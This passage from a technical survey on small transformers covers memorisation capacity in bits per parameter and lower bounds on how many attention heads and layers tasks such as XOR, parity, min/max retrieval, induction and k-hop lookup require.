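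$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log_2 V+\log_2 p_i\right)$$

bits. The answers must be random for this to measure memory, because a model could otherwise work them out from a rule.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on artificial datasets of facts that each consist of a thing, an attribute and a value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). They then counted how many bits of this knowledge the models could produce. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even with each weight reduced to an 8-bit integer. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

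Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained transformers of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on uniformly random sequences, which contain nothing to generalise, and increased the amount of data until the total a model memorised stopped growing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

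That range may be too high for small models. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to two-layer, single-head transformers trained to map pairs of numbers to random labels. Capacity grew by about 0.785 bits for each added parameter, less than a quarter of the figure for random sequences.

The three figures differ partly because the researchers count different things. In a random sequence, every token is new information, so every token adds to the total. With random labels, only the labels count, although the model also uses weights to tell inputs apart. A stored fact counts only if the model can produce it, and the model also has to learn how sentences express facts. The models differ too, and Song and Ye's are mostly much smaller. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the difference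 each explains. The 0.785 figure comes from the setup most similar to a small transformer that has to return one answer per input.

Training time matters as well. Song and Ye measured how many epochs (complete passes through the training data) their models took to reach 99% accuracy on random labels. The number depended almost entirely on the fraction $f$ of the estimated capacity that the labels took up:

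$$\text{epochs}\approx 12.07\,e^{11.1f}$$

This gives about 37 epochs if the labels fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. A model trained for 100 epochs would need about five times as many parameters as the capacity estimate suggests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites Lu and colleagues' calculation that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, within 100 epochs would take about 1,000 billion parameters.

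All of these figures come from trained models, so they tell us more about what transformers can learn than about what they can represent. A weight stored as an 8-bit integer can hold at most 8 bits, and trained models use about a quarter of that, or 2 bits. Some other way of setting the same weights might store more, so 2 bits per parameter is an empirical estimate, not a mathematical limit.

### What a table for addition would cost

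We can use these estimates to ask whether small transformers fail at modular addition because they have too little storage. Both and colleagues also trained models on addition modulo 26. Since $a+b$ equals $b+a$, a table of all sums of two numbers has $26\times27/2=351$ entries. Each entry takes 4.70 bits, so the table needs about 1,650 bits, or 825 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The table below repeats this calculation for larger tables and for the other two storage estimates.

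| Stored table, modulo 26 | Entries | Bits | Parameters at 0.785 bits each | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, order ignored | 351 | 1,650 | 2,100 | 825 | 460 |
| Pairs, each order separately | 676 | 3,180 | 4,050 | 1,590 | 880 |
| Triples, order ignored | 3,276 | 15,400 | 19,600 | 7,700 | 4,300 |
| Triples, each order separately | 17,576 | 82,600 | 105,000 | 41,300 | 22,900 |

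Even the smallest model in the series, at width 8, has more than 825 parameters. At Song and Ye's lower figure, storing the pair table would require a width of about 12, which is still close to the bottom of the range.

Both and colleagues show the transition for addition modulo 26 only in plots, but the benefit of joint training gives a lower limit on the model size addition needs. The jointly trained models have at least about 870 parameters, the size of a model of width 8. Where joint training cut the required size sevenfold, addition alone therefore needed more than 6,000 parameters. That is over seven times the 825 parameters needed to store the modulo-26 pair table. For modulo 10, storing the 55 pairs takes only 183 bits, or about 90 parameters, and 6,000 is more than sixty times that.

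The comparison is fair only if the models would otherwise store addition as a table. Work by Both and colleagues gives some support for this. A shuffled table has no rule to exploit, yet they found one modulo 26 nearly as hard to learn as the real table when models trained on it alone.

#### What the pair table leaves out

The expressions in these experiments can have three operands, so a table of pairs doesn't cover them all. A model could also store the sums of triples. Storing each order separately takes about 41,300 parameters at 2 bits each, which could by itself account for a fairly large transition. But such a table would fail the test on held-out triplets, where a guess among 26 answers is right about 4% of the time. A table that ignores order can pass that test and takes about 7,700 parameters. A transition near 7,700 parameters would therefore not rule out memorisation, even though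 it is well above the 825 needed for a table of unordered pairs.

Using the pair table twice keeps storage at 351 entries but adds work that the 1,650-bit figure doesn't include. The model has to hold the intermediate sum during the next lookup and encode it in a form that can be used as input to the same table. It also has to find the innermost bracket, identify the operation, and write out the rest of the expression unchanged.

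The results for the maximum help to estimate how much these extras matter. Models that find the maximum must process the same brackets and operands, and a table of the maximum of two numbers also has 351 entries, though it needs somewhat fewer bits because large answers are more common. Yet models learn the maximum at smaller sizes than they need for addition, so reading the expression and storing a table of that length can't explain most of the difference in size.

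Limited training time could explain some of the gap, since a model with little spare capacity memorises slowly. It can't explain the whole gap, because in the curriculum experiment a model that failed to learn addition from random weights had enough storage for it.

#### When the threshold is close to the storage estimate

Song and Ye found that storage and model size matched much more closely in modular division, which means dividing one number by another modulo a prime. Each model trained on half of the possible pairs. For the prime 113, that half contains 6,328 answers, or about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model would need about 55,000 parameters to store them. The smallest models that solved the task had slightly fewer.

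The models' accuracy on new pairs is evidence against their storing a table, despite the match. They answered the other half of the pairs almost perfectly, and a table of all the answers would take about 86,600 bits, twice as much as a model of that size is estimated to hold. Song and Ye conclude that training found solutions more compact than the raw data. A model can therefore have learned a rule even when the transition falls almost exactly at the storage estimate.

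The storage estimate gives a minimum size only for models that memorise. An arbitrary table has no shorter description, so a model with too little storage must get some entries wrong, but a model that uses the structure of addition or division can be smaller than the table. A transition at a size far above the minimum needs another explanation, such as a processing step that the architecture makes difficult or a solution that training rarely finds.

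## Tasks that need more than one attention head

At each position, an attention head computes one weighted average of the input. If a task depends on two different averages, a layer with a single head may not be able to compute both, even with many parameters. The smallest task where this happens is exclusive or (XOR), the parity of two bits, which is 1 for the strings 01 and 10 and 0 for 00 and 11.

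### One head and two bits

Suppose the model reads its answer from an extra token after the two bits. This token's query is the same for every string, so a zero always has the same weight $a_0$ before normalisation and the same value vector $v_0$, and a one always has $a_1$ and $v_1$. For 00, the head averages two copies of $v_0$ and outputs $v_0$. For 11, it outputs $v_1$. For 01 and 10, it outputs

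$$\frac{a_0v_0+a_1v_1}{a_0+a_1}$$

which is a point on the straight line between $v_0$ and $v_1$.

If a linear classifier turns this vector into the answer, it multiplies each component by a fixed weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so its value for 01 lies between its values for 00 and 11. If 00 and 11 are both below the threshold, 01 is below it too, and the classifier gets 01 wrong. Hsu and Xu credit this argument to an April 2026 post by Karthik Viswanathan and note that it holds for vectors of any length and any numerical precision. A wider head therefore fails in the same way.

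Encoding the bits' positions doesn't help either. Multiplying the classifier's sum by the total attention weight leaves its sign unchanged and splits it into a contribution $f(x_1)$ from the first bit and a contribution $g(x_2)$ from the second. For XOR, $f(0)+g(1)$ and $f(1)+g(0)$ would have to be positive, and $f(0)+g(0)$ and $f(1)+g(1)$ negative. But both pairs add up to $f(0)+f(1)+g(0)+g(1)$, which can't be both positive and negative.

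Two heads are enough if one computes OR (whether at least one bit is 1) and the other computes AND (whether both bits are 1). In both heads, each bit's value is the bit itself, 0 or 1. The OR head gives 1s nine times the weight of 0s, and the AND head gives 0s nine times the weight of 1s.

| Input | OR head | AND head | OR minus AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
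| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The layer adds its heads' outputs, so negating the AND head's values makes the sum equal the last column. A threshold of 0.4 then gives XOR, and each head needs only one dimension.

An ordinary transformer layer can compute the XOR of two bits with one head, because its feed-forward part is not linear. If the head outputs the average $t$ of the bits, which is 0, 0.5 or 1, then $t-2\max(0,\,t-0.5)$ is 0, 0.5 or 0, which is half the XOR. This takes two feed-forward units, and even a model of width 8 usually has 32.

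Whether one head is enough also depends on the position where the model gives its answer. At the position of the second bit, the query can depend on that bit, so the head can attend to the first bit if the two differ and to the second if they match. With a value of 1 at the first position and −1 at the second, the sign of the output is the answer. Hsu and Xu describe a similar case from Tesfaye and colleagues, in which the input contains two tokens, a pointer to one of them, and a final marker, and the model must return the token the pointer selects. One head with a linear classifier can't do this at the marker's position, but two can. If the model answers at the pointer's position, one head is enough.

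### Parity of longer strings

Hsu and Xu extend the XOR argument to $n$ bits and to stronger read-outs. Their read-out is a polynomial of degree $D$ in the components of the layer's output, and its sign gives the answer. A linear classifier has degree 1, while a polynomial of degree 2 can also multiply pairs of components. For a layer with $H$ heads, they prove that parity of $n$ bits requires

$$D\times H\ge n$$

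In the proof, each head's output is a fraction. The numerator is the weighted sum of the values and the denominator is the sum of the weights, both linear in the bits. Over a common denominator, the sum of $H$ such fractions has a numerator and a denominator of degree at most $H$. Substituting this sum into the read-out and multiplying by the common denominator $D$ times gives a polynomial in the bits of degree at most $DH$. The multiplication doesn't change the sign because the denominator is always positive.

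The last step uses the result in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) that a polynomial whose sign gives the parity of $n$ bits has degree at least $n$. Averaging the polynomial over all strings with $k$ ones gives a polynomial in $k$ of no higher degree. Its sign must alternate at $k=0,1,\dots,n$, so it crosses zero at least $n$ times and must have degree at least $n$.

The bound is also attainable. By giving ones $1+c$ times the weight of zeros, a head can output $a+b/(n+ck)$ for any vectors $a$ and $b$. With a different $c$ for each of $H$ heads, the layer can produce any polynomials in $k$ of degree up to $H$, all divided by the same positive number. For four bits and two heads, one component can be $(k-0.5)(k-1.5)$ and another $(k-2.5)(k-3.5)$, each divided by that number. Their product is a degree-2 read-out that is positive when the number of ones is even and negative when it is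 odd.

For eight bits, a layer could have eight heads and a linear classifier, four heads and a read-out of degree 2, or one head and a read-out of degree 8. The lower bound holds for value vectors of any length, so width can't make up for missing heads in this setting.

Most functions of the number of ones, $k$, need fewer heads than parity. Hsu and Xu show that for any such function, $D\times H$ only has to reach the number of times the answer changes as $k$ goes from 0 to $n$. Parity changes $n$ times, which is the maximum. Majority changes once, so one head and a linear classifier are enough, which agrees with the one-dimensional solution of Zsámboki and colleagues.

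The bound doesn't apply directly to a standard transformer, because its feed-forward part is not a polynomial of fixed degree. One head and a feed-forward part are enough to compute the parity of eight bits, so a shortage of heads can't explain why the transformer of Altabaa and colleagues failed to learn it.

### Minimum and maximum together

For two bits, AND is the minimum and OR is the maximum, so the two-head solution to XOR finds both. Hsu and Xu study the case where the input is a list of $n$ whole numbers from 1 to $M$ and two linear classifiers must read the minimum and the maximum from the same vector.

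A single head can easily find either the minimum or the maximum of a list. To find the minimum, the head gives smaller numbers much higher scores, so its output is close to the smallest number's value vector. Hsu and Xu show that vectors with about $8\ln M$ components, each 1 or −1, are enough for a linear classifier to identify that number. A second head with the opposite scores finds the maximum.

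A single head can't favour both ends of the range. With the scores suggested earlier for the maximum, which rise by 3 with each step in value, a 2 has less than a billionth of the weight of a 9 and hardly affects the output. If one head is to support both classifiers, its value vectors have to compensate. Let them have $d$ components, each a multiple of $2^{-p}$, and length at most $\ell$. Hsu and Xu prove that

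$$d\,(1+p+\log_2 \ell)\;\ge\;\min\left\{\left\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\tfrac{n-1}{2}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

The left side is roughly the number of bits needed to write down one value vector. With one head, this number must grow at least as fast as the smaller of $\sqrt M$ and $n$. With two heads, it only needs to grow slightly faster than the logarithm of $M$.

The proof begins with the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, which implies that the numbers from 1 to $M$ include an increasing chain of about $\sqrt M$ numbers along which the attention weights either never fall or never rise. Suppose they never fall, which makes the minimum the hard part. The classifier must recognise a small number $x$ in a list where the other $n-1$ entries are all copies of a larger number from the chain, each with at least as much weight as $x$. There must therefore be a direction in which the value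 vector of $x$ has component 1 and the value vectors of all larger numbers in the chain have components smaller than $1/(n-1)$.

If those small components were exactly zero, the vectors would be linearly independent, and the head would need one dimension for every number in the chain. Nonzero components allow fewer dimensions, but a volume argument shows that the range of lengths and precisions must then grow exponentially, so the head needs more bits per component. The same argument applies to the maximum if the weights never rise along the chain.

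For the tasks in most small-transformer experiments, this bound is too weak to matter. With ten digits, its right side is at most 4. With a million different numbers and lists of length 2,001, it is 1,000, while the explicit construction's two heads use about 980 in the same units. The difference becomes large only for bigger problems. With a hundred million numbers and lists of length 20,001, one head needs at least 10,000, while two heads use about 1,360.

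Hsu and Xu leave open whether the bound holds for nonlinear read-outs in general, but prove a limit for smooth ones. Suppose $i<j$ and $j has at least as much attention weight as $i$. In a list of $n$ numbers with one $i$ and the rest $j$'s, replacing the $i$ with another $j$ changes the minimum but moves the head's output by at most $1/n$ of the distance between the two value vectors. The read-out has to turn this small movement into a different answer, so it must become steeper as lists get longer. If $i$ has more weight, the same argument applies to the maximum, using a list of $i$'s with one $j$.

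### Searching for several features

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, put a full feed-forward network after the attention layer and ask how large it has to be. They study $D$-retrieval tasks, in which the answer depends on $D$ features of the input:

$$y=F\left(z_1,\dots,z_D\right),\qquad z_i=\min_{t\in S_i} f_i(x_t)$$

Each feature $z_i$ is the smallest value that a function $f_i$ takes over a set $S_i$ containing at least a quarter of the input positions, and the function $F$ combines these features. The paper's introductory example, with $D=2$, is the sum of a list's maximum and minimum. The maximum can be computed this way because it is the negative of the minimum of the negated entries.

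With $D$ heads, each head can find one feature, and two dimensions per head are enough. To bring the largest error over all inputs below $\epsilon$, the feed-forward networks need a number of parameters proportional to $1/\epsilon^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on how hard the functions are to approximate and not on the length $T$ of the input. With $s<D$ heads of dimension $h$, the number is at least on the order of $1/\epsilon^{k}$, where

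$$k=\frac{T/4-s-D+1}{(h+1)s+1}-1$$

For two features and one head of dimension 2, the exponent $k$ is 2.5 at 64 tokens and 6.5 at 128. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore multiplies the minimum number of parameters by about 320 at 64 tokens and by about 3 million at 128.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. If there are fewer heads than features, at least one feature has no head focused on the inputs that determine it. Yu and colleagues construct so many variations of these inputs that two of them must produce almost the same attention output, although their correct answers differ by at least $3\epsilon$. The feed-forward network has to separate these two outputs, which requires a very steep function. The theorem also caps the size of every weight, so the network can become that steep only by adding units.

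Wider heads weaken this bound. For a single head of dimension 32 and two features, $k$ is positive only for inputs of more than 144 tokens, so the theorem doesn't limit such a head at the lengths of 8 to 32 common in algorithmic experiments. A single head is sufficient once it is wide enough to hold the whole input. If each token is one number, stored in its own component, a head with equal attention weights outputs all $T$ numbers, divided by $T$, and the feed-forward part can compute the answer from them. Yu and colleagues prove that this needs only a moderate number of parameters, although the width has to grow with the length.

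#### A transition at four heads

To test the theory, Yu and colleagues trained one-layer models on a task with four features. Each input was a sequence of 8 to 128 random vectors, and the answer was the sum of four maxima, each measured along a different fixed direction. The models had one to five heads of a fixed dimension, so adding heads also added width and weights.

The error fell with each additional head and dropped sharply at four, to about a millionth of the variance of the answers. With three heads or fewer, the error grew with input length, and enlarging the feed-forward networks reduced it gradually. With four heads, longer inputs didn't make the task harder. A second series of experiments varied the number of heads while keeping the total width close to 32. It showed similar trends, so extra width alone can't explain the improvement. Tasks with three features gave similar results.

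Yu and colleagues report the best result among several seeds, so the experiment is better evidence of what the models can represent than of how often training succeeds. It doesn't prove that a model with three heads can't do better, because training may have missed a better solution. A lack of heads is still the most likely cause, because the position of the drop matches the number of features.

The experiments with real data are harder to interpret. The effect of input length disappeared at around 12 heads in a two-layer model that ranks text passages, and at around 10 in a four-layer image classifier. Nobody knows in advance how many features these tasks have, so the results don't test a prediction. The head dimension was also fixed, so models with more heads were wider.

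### Dividing a fixed key dimension among heads

In the XOR and $D$-retrieval results, several heads help because the answer combines several averages. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) shows that they can help even when each token has to find only one other token. Adler considers a vocabulary of $m$ tokens, each with one fixed partner. Given any selection of these tokens, the layer has to use its queries and keys to identify which ones are partners. Adler limits the total key dimension, which is the number of heads times the head dimension.

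The task becomes difficult when the vocabulary is much larger than the width $d$, because the token vectors then overlap. A head that uses a token's vector to look up its partner also picks up weak traces of the partners of hundreds of other tokens.

Adler reduces this interference by assigning each head a block of $B$ tokens. Its query and key matrices then contain only the relations of that block, so they pick up fewer traces. In his construction, a correct pair gets a score proportional to the head dimension $h$, while the noise is about

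$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{h\log m}$$

The signal exceeds the noise only if $h$ is at least on the order of $(B/d)^2\log m$. If one head handles all $m$ tokens, its key dimension must grow as $(m/d)^2\log m$. If $m/d$ heads each handle $d$ tokens, each head needs a dimension on the order of $\log m$, and the total key dimension grows as $(m/d)\log m$. For 512 tokens at width 64, eight heads would need about an eighth of the total key dimension that a single head needs, ignoring constant factors.

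A counting argument shows that no design can use a much smaller total key dimension than the version with many heads. The query and key matrices have $2d$ weights for each unit of total key dimension, and together these weights must be able to encode every possible set of relations. The total key dimension must therefore be at least about $(m/d)\log m$ for any number of heads. Adler has shown that his own single-head design needs the larger amount, but not that every single-head design does.

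This calculation takes the highest score among the heads and compares it with a threshold. A nonlinear step is essential because adding the raw scores would make several small heads equivalent to one large one. A standard softmax also provides such a step, but it raises the requirement for the multi-head design to about $(m/d)(\log m)^2$. The multi-head design still has an advantage when the vocabulary is large enough relative to the width.

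#### Evidence from trained layers

Adler trained query and key matrices on vocabularies of 64 to 512 tokens at widths of 16 to 64, and looked for the smallest total key dimension that scored 0.99 on a combined measure of missed and false pairs. That dimension closely followed $1.19\,(m\log m)/d$. The best number of heads rose roughly in line with $m/d$, and the heads were small, with 5 to 24 dimensions each.

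The benefit of extra heads mostly disappeared when the vocabulary was only twice the width. In a version of the task that also required passing on a message from the partner, one head did about as well as several with 64 tokens at width 32. One head sometimes beat 16 when the total key dimension was small, which left each of the 16 with very short keys. At width 16, the single-head model failed, but models with four or more heads succeeded.

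The largest experiment used a full transformer layer with a vocabulary of 6,144 tokens and fixed token vectors of width 768 from OpenAI's GPT-2 language model. For each query token, the model had to recall its partner from training, find the pair in the input that contained this partner, and return the other member of the pair. Each pair occupied a single position, so the model never needed to attend to two positions at once.

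Adler found that splitting the total key dimension among several heads gave much better accuracy at every total from 64 to 512. The number of weights stayed the same, so model size can't explain the gain. With a total of 512, models with several heads came close to solving the task. Splitting too finely hurt accuracy, as with eight heads at a total of 64, where each head had only eight dimensions.

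Part of the single head's disadvantage came from training rather than limited capacity. At total key dimensions of 256 and above, some single-head runs ended with almost no correct answers, while the others reached about 81%. A head with 256 dimensions can do everything a head with 128 can, because training could set the extra components to zero and rescale the rest. Single-head models with 128 dimensions did better than the collapsed runs, so those runs must have failed to find a better solution that their models could represent.

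### Six tasks in one model

A model trained jointly on several tasks may also need several attention patterns. *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2022) reports an early experiment. The inputs were sequences of items, each with one of five shapes, five colours and five textures. A token at the start specified which of six tasks to perform: copying the sequence, reversing it, grouping the items by shape or by colour, or sorting them by all three features with either shape or colour first.

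A one-layer model with one head could learn to copy or reverse a sequence, and a two-layer model with one head per layer could learn to sort one. But the same two-layer model failed to learn all six tasks together. Two-layer models with more heads learned them and also performed well on sequences of 26 to 50 items, although their training sequences had at most 25. Li and McClelland controlled for the total number of parameters, so the models with more heads were not simply larger.

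The number of heads didn't have to match the number of tasks. The best model had one head in the first layer and four in the second. When Li and McClelland switched off individual heads, they found that most contributed to several tasks. Removing one nearly redundant head hardly changed accuracy when the model received the correct earlier outputs, and improved accuracy when the model had to continue from its own outputs.

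Models generally did better with extra heads in the second layer than in the first. A likely reason is that the first layer computes an item's query before the item has received any information about the task. A first-layer head can attend to the task token, but it can't rank the items differently for different tasks. By the second layer, the task information has reached every item, so a head can match items by shape in one task and by colour in another. Li and McClelland suggest that a narrow first layer suits tasks that share a first step, such as grouping by shape and sorting by shape.

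The experiment doesn't settle whether the single-head model lacked capacity. Li and McClelland trained each design with four seeds for a fixed number of steps, and adding heads can also make training more likely to find a solution. If a single-head model learned all six tasks from better starting weights, that would show it had enough capacity, as the curriculum experiment showed for addition.

### Using more of the input

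In some tasks, a model with too few heads still works but needs more data in its input. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) uses generated sequences in which the probabilities for each token depend on the token a fixed number of places earlier. This distance, called the lag, differs between sequences, and the model has to infer it to predict the next token. The best answer is a set of probabilities rather than one certain token, so the task is not strictly algorithmic, but researchers can still compute that answer exactly.

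Their solution has three layers. At each position, the first layer measures how well each possible lag explains the current token. The second collects these scores from the whole sequence, and the third attends to the token at the lag with the highest total and copies it.

The number of heads matters in the second layer. With three possible lags, the scores of neighbouring positions share some components of the vector, so averaging neighbours would mix evidence for different lags. Each head therefore reads only every third position. A single head misses two thirds of the sequence, so covering all of it takes three heads with staggered starting points.

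A single-head version therefore uses the same method with less evidence. In a 128-token sequence with lags of 1, 2 and 3, it uses about 42 of the 125 available positions. In a 16-token sequence, it uses 5 of 13, which makes a wrong guess more likely. If the possible lags are not consecutive, the construction may need more heads than there are lags. For example, lags of 1, 2 and 6 require between three and six heads.

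The first construction needs one head per lag, but this requirement depends on the design of the other layers. For any two lags, D'Angelo and colleagues found a different third layer that lets one head match the performance of two, and their experiments confirmed that one head is enough. Other solutions may also need fewer heads than lags when there are three or more lags.

### What can replace a head

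The strictest results apply to models with one layer and a linear classifier. A standard transformer has a feed-forward part after each attention layer, which removes the XOR limit and can partly make up for missing heads. In the four-feature experiment by Yu and colleagues, larger feed-forward networks lowered the error of models with three heads, so having too few heads made those models inefficient but did not completely block them. Longer inputs require larger feed-forward networks to compensate, so the number of heads becomes a practical limit as inputs grow.

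Width can replace heads if the token vector is long enough to hold every number the answer depends on. A list of 32 digits needs only 32 components, so a model of width 128 has room for it, and the feed-forward part can in principle compute the answer. In Adler's setting, wider token vectors help for another reason, which is that they overlap less. Lengthening only the queries and keys of a single head did not have the same effect in his GPT-2 experiment.

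More heads can't always make up for a small head dimension. Yu and colleagues cite work by Amsel and colleagues in which finding the nearest match to a vector requires exponentially many heads if each head has too few key dimensions.

Additional layers can also substitute for heads. A two-layer model with one head per layer can find the maximum of a list in the first layer and the minimum in the second, as long as it keeps the maximum. Yu and colleagues conjecture that $D$-retrieval is efficient only if the number of layers times the number of heads per layer is at least $D$. They saw a transition at that point in two-layer models, but they have no proof for more than one layer.

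These alternatives explain how the single-head models of Both and colleagues could learn addition, maximum and median together. The models' repeated block included a feed-forward part, and because the models wrote down intermediate results, they never had to find a maximum and a minimum in the same step.

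## Depth: tasks that need more layers

Heads in the same layer all read the same input vectors, so none can use another's output. A later layer can use those outputs because it computes its queries, keys and values from vectors that include them. Extra layers therefore matter most when one lookup depends on the result of another.

### The induction task in two layers

The induction task is the simplest common example. In the sequence c b a d b, the last token is b and a follows the earlier b, so the answer is a.

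In the first layer of the standard solution, each position attends to the previous position and copies that token into unused components of its own vector.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | b | a | d | b |
| Token copied from the previous position | none | c | b | a | d |

In the second layer, the last position uses its own token, b, as the query, and the copied tokens serve as keys. Only position 3 has a copied b, so the head attends there and returns that position's own token, a. If b had occurred several times, a small bonus for later positions would make the head attend to the most recent match.

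A head in the first layer can't make this match because the vector at position 3 still contains only the token a and its position. The head can find the earlier b at position 2, but the vector there has no information about the next token. A one-layer model would instead have to carry enough of the sequence to the last position for the feed-forward part to work out the answer there. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that this takes a very large layer.

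#### Why one layer has to be so large

The proof uses a problem in which Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she may send Bob only one message, it must be at least $k$ bits long, because each of her $2^k$ possible strings needs a different message.

Bob can get his answer from a model that solves the induction task. Alice and Bob build a sequence of $n=2k+1$ tokens in which Alice's bits alternate with slots for Bob. Bob puts a question mark in the slot before the bit he wants and zeros in his other slots, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The model outputs the token after the earlier question mark, which is 0, the bit Bob wants.

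Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, so Alice can calculate her tokens' share of it without knowing Bob's. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds his own tokens, computes the layer's output and reads off the answer. With $H$ heads, vectors of width $d$ and $p$ bits of precision, her message has at most $C\,H\,d\,p$ bits for some constant $C$. It must have at least $k$, so

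$$H\,d\,p\;\ge\;\frac{k}{C}=\frac{n-1}{2C}$$

A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows as $\log n$. The product of heads, width and precision therefore grows as $n$ for one layer and as $\log n$ for two, an exponential difference.

The proof allows any feed-forward part, so enlarging that part doesn't help here, although it did for XOR. But the bound is weak for short sequences. With one head, width 64 and 16-bit numbers, Alice sends 65 numbers, and the proof rounds each to 48 binary places. The proof therefore rules out this model only for sequences longer than about 6,000 tokens. If a one-layer model of this size fails at length 32, something else must be the cause, such as training. Sanford and colleagues mention experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task, while two-layer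 models could learn it.

### Matching several tokens at once

An induction head matches only one token. To match the last $k$ tokens, a model has to compare them with earlier runs of $k$ tokens. Researchers study this with $k$-th order Markov sequences, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the previous $k$ tokens. These probabilities change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to estimate them by counting which tokens followed the same $k$ tokens earlier in the sequence. In `a b c a b d a b` with $k=2$, the pair `a b` has been followed once by `c` and once by `d`, so the estimate is 50% for each.

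*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi et al., 2024) shows that three layers with one head each can represent this estimate for any $k$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers, still with one head each.

In the two-layer solution, the first head attends to the previous $k$ tokens with weights that triple at each step back. With $k = 2$, if b is one place back and c two places back, the head outputs a quarter of the vector for b plus three quarters of the vector for c. Because the weights are unequal, the output depends on the order of the tokens as well as their identity.

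The second layer compares the $k$ tokens before each position with the $k$ tokens at the end of the sequence. This requires two records, one that excludes the current token and one that includes it. The three-layer version computes them in separate layers, and a two-layer version can compute them with two heads. If the two-layer version has only one head, the feed-forward part has to derive the second record from the first. For example, if the current token is $a$, it turns $3b+9c$ into $a+3b$ by adding $a$ and removing $9c$. It can identify the token to remove because the oldest token always has more than two thirds of the total weight.

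The required precision increases with $k$, even though the number of layers and heads stays fixed. With $k=10$, the most recent of the ten tokens has a weight of about 0.00003, and the model must still detect when that token differs.

The feed-forward part is essential to this saving. Rajaraman and colleagues proved a lower bound for transformers without it, under an assumption about the attention patterns. By this bound, when $k=10$, a two-layer model needs at least eight heads in its first layer, and a model with one head per layer needs at least five layers.

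Training can find a similar solution. In a two-layer, single-head model trained on third-order sequences, the first layer's attention rose over the three previous positions and dropped to zero beyond them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that training succeeds only for first-order sequences ($k=1$), with most of the model fixed at nearly ideal settings before training.

### Chains of lookups

The $k$-hop task requires $k$ lookups, each starting from the result of the last. Going one step per layer would take $k+1$ layers, including the first one that copies the previous tokens. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that far fewer are enough:

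$$L=\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$$

Each layer needs only one head, and the width doesn't have to grow with $k$ or with the length of the input.

The saving is possible because all positions do their lookups at the same time. Take the sequence c d c d b d c d b a c a, with positions numbered from 1. Starting at position 12, four hops lead to positions 11, 8, 7 and 4 in turn. After two layers, every position has stored the destination of its own first hop. In the third layer, position 12 attends to 11 and copies its stored destination, 8, which is two hops from 12. Meanwhile, position 8 attends to 7 and copies 4. In the fourth layer, position 12 attends to 8 and copies 4, which completes four hops. The answer is the token at position 4, d.

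Each further layer doubles the distance. From the third layer on, every layer performs the same operation, so a model that repeats one block, such as the one in Both et al., could in principle reuse the same weights for those layers.

Small transformers probably cannot do much better. Sanford and colleagues show that many computers with limited memory, exchanging messages in rounds, can imitate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. According to a standard conjecture, such computers need about $\log N$ rounds to distinguish one ring of $N$ points from two rings of half the size. If the conjecture is true, the depth needed for $k$ hops must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$, unless width times heads grows almost as fast as $k$. The conjecture also implies that small transformers need more layers to decide whether a graph is connected as the distances between its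 points increase.

#### What trained models learned

To test the theory, Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on a mixture of 0 to 16 hops. Each sequence had 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, and each model had four heads and a width of 128.

| Layers | Parameters | Most hops learned with small error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413,440 | 1 |
| 3 | 611,712 | 2 |
| 4 | 809,984 | 4 |
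| 5 | 1,008,256 | 8 |
| 6 | 1,206,528 | 16, the most tested |

The results match the formula when the number of hops is a power of two. For numbers in between, the trained models needed an extra layer. For example, the formula allows three layers for three hops, but the three-layer model's error rose quickly beyond two hops. A method that only doubles the distance at each layer would also need four layers for three hops.

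The models' attention patterns support this explanation. In the six-layer model, one head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and one in the second attended to the destination of the first hop. Heads in later layers attended to destinations several hops away.

Models with too few layers still got some answers right on longer chains. Sanford and colleagues point out that the width of 128 exceeded the sequence length, so a model could store much of the sequence in one vector and do more of the computation in its feed-forward parts. With only four letters, the model also rarely had to look far back.

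### When doubling is impossible

Doubling works only if each position can compute its part of the chain before the model has determined where the chain starts. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) studies a task that prevents this. The input contains $L$ lookup tables, a starting number and a query. The model looks up the starting number in the first table, combines the result with an item from the query to find an entry in the second table, and so on through the last table.

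The query comes at the end of the input, so in a left-to-right model the table entries can't attend to it and can't compute which entry comes next. The tables also appear in reverse order, with the longest first.

For any fixed $L$, a model with $L+1$ layers can solve the task with a size that grows as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, while a model with $L$ layers needs a size that grows as a power of $n$. Unlike the lower bound for $k$-hop induction, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

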